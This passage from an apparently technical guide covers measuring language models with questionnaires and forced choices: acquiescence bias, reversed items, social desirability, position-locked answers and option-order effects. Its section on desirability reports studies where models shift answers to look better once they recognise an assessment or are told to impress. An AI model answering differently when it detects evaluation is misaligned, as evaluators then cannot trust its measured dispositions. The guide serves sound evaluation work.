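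*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of reversed items on three models, using a 50-item inventory that about a million people had answered online. It defines "agree bias" as the average recoded answer to forward items minus the average for reversed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, this equals the sum of the two raw means minus 6, which is twice the bias in the additive model of a rating. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5, which corresponds to an upward bias of roughly 0.3 to 0.75 points on every answer. But people's scores vary too, and GPT-4's was higher than 89% of them, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

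### What the correlation between the two halves shows

The largest study of this kind is Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. It treats each of 56 models as a respondent. Forty-six had open weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models answered 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure a single trait. Five measured the traits in a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 came from a set of risk-taking questionnaires and tasks that 1,507 people had completed.

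A choice task can also have reversed items. If the risky lottery is option B in some problems and option A in others, a model that favors risk will switch letters, while one that favors the letter B will keep choosing B.

The analysis applies the additive model to each respondent's forward mean and reversed mean. Suppose that the trait varies between respondents with variance T and the bias varies with variance B, independently of the trait. Respondents with a larger bias have higher values of both means, which contributes +B to the covariance between them. Respondents with a stronger trait have a higher forward mean and a lower reversed mean, which contributes −T. Each mean on its own has variance T + B. Therefore:

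covariance = B − T

correlation = (B − T) / (B + T)

bias share = B / (B + T) = (1 + correlation) / 2

Respondents differ mainly in the trait if the correlation is negative, and mainly in bias if it is positive. This holds even if trait and bias are related, because their covariance enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The bias share does depend on trait and bias being independent, because the two means have different variances if they are related. Random noise in the answers pulls the correlation toward zero and the share toward 50%, but this effect is negligible with at least 24 items in each half.

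The table gives the correlations for the five personality traits. The middle column leaves out five models that answered every item with the same number.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

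The bias shares are 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Without the five constant responders, the formula gives about 78–87% for models, so the result does not depend on these extreme cases.

The evidence that more capable models show less bias is uneven. Among the open models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25), and none of the correlations was significant. The proprietary models matched the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but had roughly twice the median person's bias on openness and extraversion. Their forward–reverse correlations were weaker but still positive, and ten models are too few for a firm estimate.

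Agreement bias also appears in a more recent model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that GPT-6 Luna agreed more than the people whose profiles it was given. The difference was 0.53 human standard deviations when the model wrote its answers as text, and 1.48 when a second service under the same name returned a probability for each point of the scale. The two services also differed in prompt and sampling, and may not run the same weights, so it is unclear why the two results differ.

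### Apparent reliability

Psychologists usually check a scale by asking whether its items agree with each other after recoding. A common summary, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the average correlation between items and with their number. The additive model explains why this check can mislead. A response bias moves two forward items in the same direction, which makes them look consistent. It moves a forward item and a recoded reversed item in opposite directions. If a share p of the items is reversed, then on a long scale:

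average covariance between recoded items = T + (1 − 2p)² × B

If no items are reversed, all of the bias counts as consistency. If a quarter are reversed, a quarter of the bias still counts, and if half are reversed, none does. On a short balanced scale, the bias even slightly lowers measured consistency, because each item is compared with one more item keyed in the opposite direction than in the same direction.

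Across the 29 instruments Meyer and colleagues gave to models, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' average correlation between items. On scales with few or no reversed items, that average was 0.61, and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally accept as good reliability. On balanced instruments, the average fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Differences in the instruments' topic and format are unlikely to explain most of this decline, because the correlation was only −0.41 when people answered the same instruments.

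*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Contreras wrote 300 items about model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. About half of the 240 agree-disagree items were reversed, yet the five resulting scales had alphas of at least .930. The scoring may explain the difference. Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted the factors best and set each item's direction by the sign of its relation to the factor, not by its intended keying. If a general tendency to agree drove the answers, forward and reversed items would relate to the factor with the same sign, and this method would score them all as forward. Comparing those signs with the intended keying would show whether this happened.

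Contreras also shows why alpha is a poor guide even when the keying is sound. Human raters judged writing samples from the 25 models. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with these judgments at .09 on average, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Only verbosity scores came close to matching the raters' judgments, with a correlation of .40, and that interval also included zero.

### Differences between models and the score of one model

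A bias share of 85% means that bias accounts for 85% of the variance in scores between models, not 85% of any one model's score. The trait's share may be low simply because the models have similar levels of the trait. Suppose every model has an agreeableness near 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the models' biases have a standard deviation of 0.25. The bias share is then 86%, yet all the models are clearly agreeable, and a balanced scale would show it.

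Meyer and colleagues also split each model's answers into a trait and a bias. The trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the models have no pronounced profile. However, this split assumes that the bias is additive. If a model would answer 4.5 on forward items and 1.5 on reversed ones, but ignores the content 60% of the time and answers 4, its means are 4.2 and 3.0, and the formulas return a trait of 3.6 and a bias of +0.6. The more often the model ignores the content, the closer the estimated trait moves to 3. A model that always gives the same number gets a trait of exactly 3, although its answers give no information about any trait. A cluster near the midpoint can therefore mean either that the models have moderate dispositions or that the content barely affected their answers.

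Models may also produce the positive correlations by failing to process the reversal. If they treated every reversed item as a forward one, both means would equal the trait and would correlate perfectly without any bias toward agreement. Meyer and colleagues tested the most obvious version of this problem by dropping every reversed item that contained a negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. This check is relevant to additivity because trouble with negation would affect only one half of the items. It does not test whether models also mishandle reversals that use an opposite word, such as "I keep my cool" on a neuroticism scale.

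A second check uses a slope. Meyer and colleagues regress the recoded score on the plain average of the raw answers. If s is the bias share, the additive model implies:

slope = (1 − 2p) / [(1 − 2p)² × (1 − s) + s]

With 30% of the items reversed, the slope is 2.5 if respondents differ only in the trait and 0.4 if they differ only in bias. Meyer and colleagues validated the test on the subscales of an impulsivity questionnaire, whose shares of reversed items vary more than those of the personality inventory. For any one scale, though, the slope is calculated from the same variances and covariance as the correlation. It adds only information about whether forward and reversed means vary equally across models. A bias twice as strong on forward items would therefore fail this test, but a bias whose strength varied from item to item would pass if it varied the same way in both halves.

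Changing the prompt is a weaker test of additivity. Meyer and colleagues reversed the order of the response scale, kept earlier items in the context, and read token probabilities instead of text. The correlation between reversed items and apparent reliability stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, so it was not caused by one particular layout. But each change applied to forward and reversed items alike, and the study compared reliability across instruments. A better test would compare each model's trait estimate under the two scale orders, since flipping the scale may change an additive bias but should not change the trait. Meyer and colleagues also suggest flipping the scale for only half of the items, which would separate trait from bias without rewording, but as far as they report, nobody has tried this yet.

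The stability of the bias is the most informative evidence on additivity. Within one questionnaire, a model's bias tends to keep its direction and size from trait to trait. This supports a general bias over misread reversals, which would make the estimated bias change with the trait. The bias is less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, and it is larger on the risk instruments (mean absolute bias 0.51) than on the personality inventory (0.30). The additive model therefore works fairly well within one questionnaire but poorly across different kinds of instrument, so a bias measured on a personality inventory should not be subtracted from answers about lotteries.

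Meyer and colleagues also compare the profile from forward items alone with the profile from reversed items alone. The mean bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 among the models, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The human figure understates individual bias because averaging thousands of people first lets their opposite biases cancel. Still, an evaluator can make most of these models appear to have a different character by using only forward or only reversed items.

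### Agreement, the word "no" and negation

The bias varies in direction as well as size. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, some models were biased toward agreement and others against it, so training models to please users cannot be the whole explanation.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a more uniform pattern. Braun gave five models 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in English, German and Polish. A neutral wording named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, the models gave 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second option under the plain yes-no wording than under the neutral one. Under the "disagree" wording, four of the five models also said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option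 under the neutral wording. Braun concludes that the models lean toward "no" whatever it means. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

The published counts do not support this conclusion when we treat the "agree" and "disagree" wordings as a forward and a reversed item. Under the "disagree" wording, "no" stands for the first option, so the number of second-option answers is the wrong baseline. A model that followed the content would say "no" to exactly one wording of each question, or 3,394 times in total. The table shows the models' results in English, and its last column is half the difference between each model's count of "no" answers and 3,394, as a share of the questions.

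| Model | "No" when asked if it agrees | "No" when asked if it disagrees | Total | Lean to "no" in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 | −13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 | −10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 | −14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 | −15 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 | +1 |

By this measure, four models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. But all five endorsed the first option less often under both wordings than under the neutral one. That looks more like a tendency to avoid endorsing propositions than a preference for the word "no". Missed reversals could also explain the counts for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, which often answered "yes" to both wordings. They cannot explain the counts for Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B, which gave disagreeing answers far more often than either a correct or a careless reading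 would produce. With only one prompt per wording, the data don't support further conclusions.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models 14,320 questions with known answers about words such as "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on whether a question expressed negation with a prefix, as in "incorrect", or with the word "not", as in "not correct". Most models favoured one answer, some "yes" and others "no". Hasan and colleagues therefore judge each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or on questions where "no" is right, whichever is lower. Only nine models beat chance on this measure. These are logic questions, not personality items, but an evaluator who reverses statements by adding "not" would be wise to try another form of reversal.

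Rewording a question is no substitute for reversing it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether taking an action was wise and then whether it was unwise, and used the same sum and difference to separate a threshold for acting from a preference for an answer word. Under five rephrasings that kept the question's direction, the models looked consistently cautious, with at most one exception each time. Under three reversed wordings, only seven models kept the sign of their threshold every time, and for four models the sign flipped under all three. A bias toward an answer word stays hidden as long as the same word always means caution.

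### Answers that make the model look good

Balanced keying does not correct for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, raises the answers to forward and reversed items alike, so subtracting the reversed-item mean from the forward-item mean removes it. On an agreeableness scale, desirability bias raises the answer to "I care about others" and lowers the answer to "I insult people", just as agreeableness itself does, so it stays in the score after the subtraction. For the same reason, the method of Meyer and colleagues counts it as trait variance.

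Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found social desirability bias in models that are now old. They varied how many items from a 100-item personality questionnaire they put in each prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores on the four traits that people admire rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. Salecha and colleagues think the models were reacting to signs that someone was assessing them. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 outright that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

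They then repeated the test on GPT-4 with every item worded forward and with every item reversed. The shift was 0.81 points on the standard questionnaire, 0.76 with all items forward and 0.38 with all items reversed. Acquiescence cannot be the sole cause, since the scores moved in the desirable direction even when every item was reversed. But a simple sum of desirability and acquiescence doesn't fit the figures, because the standard questionnaire mixes both kinds of item and its shift should therefore fall between the other two. Instead, it was as large as the shift with all items forward. The reversed version used negations, which may also have weakened the effect.

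A remedy from personnel testing is to make the model choose between statements that are about equally flattering. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs, each with statements about two different traits. The statements in each pair differed by at most 0.18 on a 1-to-9 desirability scale. If desirability adds the same amount to the appeal of both statements, it cancels out in the comparison.

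Nine models each played 50 invented people with known personalities. They answered once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the second instruction produced a significant shift toward the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they compared statements in matched pairs, it did so in 4 of 45. The pairs usually recovered the invented personalities less well, although most correlations with the true profiles stayed above 0.50. Some of this loss may be due to the design, because 60 single ratings contain more information than 30 comparisons.

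The result is strong evidence that matching works against deliberate faking, but weaker evidence about the milder shift Salecha and colleagues found, which happened without any instruction to impress. The desirability ratings came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the models tested, though Okada and colleagues compared these ratings with human norms. Pairs also reintroduce position effects, so evaluators who use them should swap left and right.

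### Responses specific to one item

A questionnaire with one answer per item cannot separate a model's general bias from its reaction to a particular statement. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, used a much larger design that can. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how concrete, exciting or funny each word is. The models gave five ratings per word on each dimension, for a total of 74.9 million. The analysis divides each rating into parts:

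rating = overall mean + word + model + model × word + noise

The word term is the models' shared rating of a word. The model term is a model's general bias, such as a tendency to give high numbers. The model × word interaction is how far one model consistently rates a word above or below what its general bias and the consensus on that word would predict. The five repetitions make it possible to distinguish this interaction from noise. Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model because every model rates every word and each term has its own variance.

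The interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it seems. To check whether the method produces spurious interactions, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data with no interaction and fitted the same model 100 times for each dimension. The spurious interaction never exceeded 0.033% of the variance.

These ratings are therefore not additive in model and word. Kriegmair and Wulff argue that the interaction reflects individual judgment, but it could also reflect response style. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others would rate high words higher and low words lower, which also counts as an interaction. If this explained the whole interaction, each model's deviations would be a stretched or shrunken copy of the others', and any model's deviations would predict another's equally well.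 But a model's deviations on one dimension were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other dimensions as from those of other models, so some of the interaction must be specific to the model. That part could still include item-specific biases, because each rating scale ran in only one direction.

### A procedure for using reversed items

An evaluator who wants to give a questionnaire to a model can proceed as follows.

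1. Balance the keying within every trait, not just over the whole questionnaire. Write some reversals with opposite words and some with negations, and check that each pair really consists of opposites. Ask each item in a fresh context, several times if the model's answers vary.

2. Score the forward and reversed halves separately. After recoding, the two scores should agree, and the gap between them is twice the estimated bias.

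3. Compare the estimated bias across traits and across pairs of items, and measure it on unrelated statements too. If it is about the same everywhere, the additive correction is reasonable. If it follows the trait, suspect missed reversals. With several models, the crossed model of Kriegmair and Wulff can separate badly matched pairs, which affect all models, from biases that are specific to one model and item.

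4. If the questionnaire concerns admired qualities, repeat it with matched pairs or under an instruction to make a good impression. Agreement between the two halves does not rule out desirability.

5. Decide before looking at the results how large a gap between the halves is acceptable, and withhold the single score when the gap is larger.

The table shows an invented model on a scale from 1 to 5.

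| Trait | Forward mean | Reversed mean | Reversed mean, recoded | Trait estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.3 | +0.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | +0.6 |

As far as acquiescence is concerned, the agreeableness score of 4.3 is safe to report, because both halves put it well above the midpoint. The neuroticism score of 2.8 is not safe to report, because one half puts the model above the midpoint and the other puts it well below. Their average is right only if the model's tendency to agree was equally strong on both kinds of item, and the bias of +0.1 on agreeableness gives no reason to assume that it was. The evaluator should report 3.4 and 2.2, with the wording that produced each, and leave out the average.

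## Telling a fixed answer letter from indifference in forced choices

When a model must choose between two options and neither is correct, an average near 0.5 across both option orders can result from several behaviours, though evaluators often take it as a sign that the model has no preference. The table shows typical counts for four invented models. Each answers a question 20 times with option X listed first as A, and 20 times with X listed second as B.

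| Behaviour | X chosen when X is A | X chosen when X is B | Average | Majority letter in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, chooses at random | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | none |
| Weak preference for X | 11 | 11 | 0.55 | A, then B |
| Always answers B | 0 | 20 | 0.50 | B, then B |
| Strong preference for X, stronger pull toward A | 20 | 2 | 0.55 | A, then A |

The last row is the earlier example with a preference of 2 and a bias of 4 in log-odds. Without the bias, that model would choose X 88% of the time.

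### Eighteen dilemmas and nine models

Won, Jang and Kim examined this problem in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026). They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each setting one value against another, such as candour against care. No law or safety rule settled the choice, and the two options were similar in length and framing. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma about 40 times with a single letter, half of the time with each arrangement of the options.

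A common way to summarise such answers is an extremity index:

extremity = mean over items of |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the share of answers in which the model chooses a designated option. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same option on each item, and 0 if P averages 0.5 on every item.

On dilemma D04, which sets fairness against the aggregate outcome, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on 20 of 20 draws in both arrangements. Because the arrangements swap the options' labels, it chose one option every time in the first and the other every time in the second. P is therefore exactly 0.50, and the item's extremity is zero. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same option in 93% of its answers, so its extremity on the same item was 0.86.

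Won and colleagues call an item position-locked if the majority letter is the same in both arrangements. A 10–10 split doesn't count as a majority. The position-lock fraction is the share of items that are locked. Each option's letter and position changed together, so this design cannot show whether Opus favored the letter B or the second position. Telling the two apart would take the crossed design described earlier, which includes lists where the label B comes before the label A.

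The last column of the table is one minus the lock fraction.

| Model | Extremity | Locked items | Approximate ceiling on extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 of 18 | 0.83 |
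| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 of 18 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 | 1.00 |

Extremity and the lock fraction correlate at −0.986, but most of this correlation follows from how the two are defined. A fully locked item has a P of 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity, so a model with 11 locked items out of 18 can score at most about 7/18, or 0.39. If every model were equally extreme on its unlocked items, the correlation would be exactly −1. The ceiling is approximate because a locked item's P can still differ from 0.5. DeepSeek exceeds its ceiling of zero because it answered B on 95% of draws, not all of them. Won and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as descriptive and base their argument on other evidence.

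### How many items lock by chance

A model with no preference and no attachment to a letter will sometimes have the same majority letter in both arrangements by luck. If it chooses at random, 20 draws split evenly with probability 0.176. It therefore has a majority letter in any one arrangement with probability 0.824, and that letter is equally likely to be A or B. When both arrangements have a majority, the letters match half of the time:

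chance of counting as locked = 0.824² / 2 = 0.339

That is about 6 of the 18 items. DeepSeek's 18 locked items are far above this floor, and Opus's 11 are also above it (p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet's 9 are not clearly above it (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues call its result undetermined.

This may be too cautious for Sonnet, because the floor of 0.339 applies to a model that is indifferent on every item. The chance of a false lock falls to 0.19 if the model prefers one option 60% of the time, and to 0.03 at 70%. Sonnet's extremity on its nine unlocked items was 0.87, so it could be indifferent on only nine or ten items in all. About three of those would be expected to lock by chance, not nine.

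The majority rule also wastes information because it treats an 11–9 split and a 20–0 split alike. Won and colleagues suggest testing each item's letter counts directly. A model with no bias toward either letter should give each one about 20 times in 40 draws, whatever its preference, because its preferred option is labeled with each letter half of the time. Such a model will give either letter 27 or more times on at most 3.9% of items. Flagging items at that threshold would produce fewer than one false alarm in 18 items on average, compared with six under the majority rule. On D04, Opus gave the same letter all 40 times, which a fair coin would do about once in 550 billion attempts.

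However, an indifferent model may not behave like a fair coin. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a coin flip answered "heads" in 85% of 200 calls. A model that favoured a letter this strongly whenever it was indifferent would count as locked on almost every such item. A result above the chance floor therefore shows that the model favours a letter or position, but not that this bias hides a preference.

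### The same models through other access paths

Won and colleagues then retested the three models with the lowest extremity on the same questions under different settings. They had first run Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. They now used the API directly, first without reasoning and then with it. DeepSeek had first run through a program that left it little room to reason. It returns no answer when it has no room to reason, so it has no result for the API without reasoning.

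| Model | Measure | Original program | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

An auditor who used only the original programs would have reported that Opus was fairly neutral about these dilemmas and DeepSeek almost completely neutral. The other readings show that this neutrality is not a stable property of the models. But they do not reveal the models' true values, because a different prompt or a chain of reasoning can create a preference as well as uncover one. Won and colleagues do not claim that they do.

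The role of reasoning is also harder to judge than it looks from the column headings. For Opus, the whole rise in extremity came from the change of program, with reasoning off before and after. Even with reasoning on at maximum effort, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, and on nine of the dilemmas it never did. Its lock fraction fell from seven items to four at this step.

In a separate test, Won and colleagues gave the later Claude Opus 5 the dilemmas in English and raised the effort setting from low to maximum. The share of prompts on which the model reasoned rose from 0 to 21.8%, while extremity stayed between 0.925 and 0.961. They take this as evidence that a small reasoning budget does not explain the lock. But at most one item was locked at any setting, so there was almost no lock for reasoning to remove.

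The instructions a program adds are another possible cause. Won and colleagues added a typical set of agent instructions to the raw API and changed nothing else. P moved by an average of 0.170 per item for Opus and 0.126 for Sonnet, but the new answers were no closer to those from the subscription program. Such instructions can therefore change the choices, but the experiment doesn't identify what caused the original lock.

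The agent instructions also eliminated Opus's refusals. Without them, it declined to give a single letter on 85 of 720 draws, sometimes on the grounds that a letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. An evaluator who sees only the letters cannot tell how many of them would have been refusals without the instructions.

Refusals can be mistaken for a fixed answer letter. Won and colleagues' first scoring program accepted any A or B that appeared in a response. On one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 39 responses were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the program counted a letter from them as the answer. Haiku appeared to have a fixed answer letter on that dilemma until they required a response to begin with its letter.

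### The same letter as a sign of indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues interpret a repeated letter differently in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes in both orders and averaged the choices. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. They argue that a model with no preference still has to answer, and may do so by always choosing the same letter. If they are right, the average of 0.5 is the correct score, and low extremity reflects real indifference.

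Mazeika and colleagues' clearest example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the sum was $3,000, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They also found that, across many models, utilities fitted to averaged choices predicted new choices better than utilities fitted without averaging.

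The example shows that a model can lock on one item without ignoring content altogether. GPT-4o didn't fit Won and colleagues' comparison of a locked model to a student who marks the first option without reading the question.

Neither result shows that the model answered A to express indifference, though. A constant bias toward A would decide the answer whenever the preference was weaker than the bias, as happened at $3,000. Averaging would also improve the predictions, because it removes much of that bias.

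The two explanations make different predictions for items where the model has a clear preference. If the model falls back on a fixed letter only when it is indifferent, the letter should have no influence on these items. A constant pull toward the letter should still shift the model's scores, even though its choice stays the same.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and read the scores directly where the weights were open. Changing an option's position could change the value a model gave it. The models' rankings stayed relatively stable, but the strength of their preferences varied, which affected choices only near indifference. This fits a constant bias toward one letter better than a letter used only to signal a tie, although the study was not designed to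 compare the two.

DeepSeek's results also count against pure indifference. It was locked on all 18 dilemmas when run through one program. With reasoning enabled, it was locked on only four, and its extremity was 0.63. If it had been indifferent on all 18, reasoning must have produced new preferences on many of them. That is possible, but a pull toward one letter that hid existing preferences explains the results at least as well.

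### Adding a tie option

A direct way to test for indifference is to let the model say it has no preference. Researchers who study human perception have long faced the same choice when they show people two stimuli, such as two lights, and ask which is brighter. They usually tell people to guess when they can't tell. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that forced guessing mixes perception with whatever bias guides the guesses, and that combining the two presentation orders makes the results uninterpretable when order matters. They recommend adding an "undecided" response and analyzing each order separately. In their simulations, the added response gave more accurate estimates.

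Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove a related result for pairwise judgments of texts. If evaluators record only forced choices, the data cannot reveal the share of ties:

observed share for X = share that prefers X + share undecided × share of undecided answers given to X

Suppose a model picks X over Y in 60% of forced choices. It might prefer X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. Or it might prefer X 20% of the time, never prefer Y, and have no preference the other 80% of the time, when it picks each equally often. More forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

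An evaluator with results from both orders can test the indifference explanation by adding a tie option. If every undecided answer goes to A, the share for X when it is labelled A is the share that prefers X plus the undecided share. When X is labelled B, it is only the share that prefers X. The gap between the orders is therefore the undecided share. In the last row of the opening table, X won 20 of 20 draws as A and 2 of 20 as B, so the model would be undecided on 90% of draws and prefer X on the other 10%. It should then choose the tie option on about 90% of draws. If a stronger pull toward A overrides a strong preference, ties should be much rarer.

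The test fails if the tie option is attractive in its own right. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives saved in 11 countries. It chose the neutral midpoint for every pair on a five-point scale, but ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The midpoint may express a real commitment to equality or just be the safest answer to a sensitive question.

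*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing pairs of abstract values. The models chose one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A model that answers "Depends" to everything provides no evidence about its locked items in particular. Evaluators should therefore offer the tie option on unlocked items too, and check that the model uses it mainly on the locked ones.

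A model's statement that it is choosing at random is not enough to show indifference either. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models questions such as whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher, in both orders. Models that claimed to choose randomly, or were told to, still favoured one social group. When models had a neutral option, their remaining choices were also highly skewed. Removing undecided answers could produce some of that skew. In the example where X wins only 60% of forced choices because 80% of answers are undecided, a tie option that took all the undecided answers would leave X with 100% of the rest, with no change in the model's preferences.

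### Widening the gap and changing the answer format

An evaluator can also make one option gradually better, as Mazeika and colleagues did with amounts of money, and record when the model stops choosing the same letter in both orders. If the model still chooses the same letter when one option is plainly better, that suggests it is ignoring the content. If it stops after a small improvement, that suggests the choice was close, but the model may have been indifferent or had a weak preference that its bias toward the letter overrode.

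Varying the size of one option can help tell a fixed answer letter from indifference. Suppose a model answers A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and the car, and does the same with $5,000 and the car, but always takes $5,000 over $3,000. It can't be exactly indifferent in both comparisons with the car, because then it would value the two sums equally. In at least one of them, the fixed letter must be hiding a preference, however weak. This method works best with quantities such as money, since it is harder to make fairness slightly more important without changing the dilemma.

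A graded answer, such as a rating from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", can reveal a leaning that a single letter hides. The evaluator still has to swap the options, because a model can favour one end of a scale just as it can favour one letter. If the favoured option changes with the order, the order is affecting the rating too. A free-text answer removes the letters, but the evaluator then has to judge which option each answer favours.

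### The diagnostic and the items it leaves out

Won and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Ask every item in both arrangements.

2. For each item, record whether the majority letter is the same in both.

3. Report the lock fraction next to every extremity score, never in place of it.

4. Do not interpret a low extremity score until position lock has been ruled out to a tolerance set in advance. Compare the uncertainty interval of the lock fraction with the chance floor, because failing to detect a lock does not prove that there is none.

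5. If many items are locked, also report extremity on the unlocked items alone.

The unlocked items need careful handling because they are a selected set. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on its seven unlocked items and 0.17 on the rest, and Sonnet's values were 0.87 and 0.09. If a constant pull toward one letter causes the lock, an item stays unlocked only when the model's preference is strong enough to overcome that pull, so excluding the locked items would exclude the weakest preferences.

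Suppose a model's preferences on six items are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 in log-odds, and its pull toward A is 2. Without the pull, its overall extremity score would be 0.68. With the pull, the first three items lock and the overall score falls to 0.48, which is too low. The score on the three unlocked items is 0.74, which is too high, even though the pull lowers those three items' scores too.

Dropping neutral answers can also change a conclusion about how a model behaves elsewhere. Mahajan and colleagues compared models' rankings of abstract values with the values the models favoured in concrete dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and dropped them, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they also did this for the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The 0.7 correlation reflects only the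 abstract comparisons in which the model took a side, so it doesn't describe the model's values in general.

Comparisons between models are safer when they rest on which option each model favours. Won and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the average difference in P, and separate out the part that comes from items where the models fall on opposite sides of 0.5. DeepSeek's distance from the other eight models ranged from 0.16 to 0.47, but none of it came from such items, because its answers averaged close to 0.5 on every item. Between Grok-3 and five of the others, these items accounted for 73–88% of the distance. The percentages are rough because there were only 18 dilemmas, but most of the disagreements remained when Won and colleagues counted only items where P was more than 0.16 away from 0.5 for both models.

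## Option order in multiple-choice tests

When a question has a correct answer, an evaluator can reorder the options to see whether the model's choice changes and whether the change makes it right or wrong. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) reordered the options in several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and found gaps in accuracy of roughly 13% to 75%, according to a summary by Khan and colleagues. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced much of the effect to the letters that label the options. The models they tested gave some letters extra probability regardless of the text beside them, and position had a further effect that varied with the model and the task.

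*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) pointed out that a model can choose each letter equally often and still change its answers when the options are reordered. An evaluator therefore has to measure letter balance and answer stability separately.

### Rotating the options

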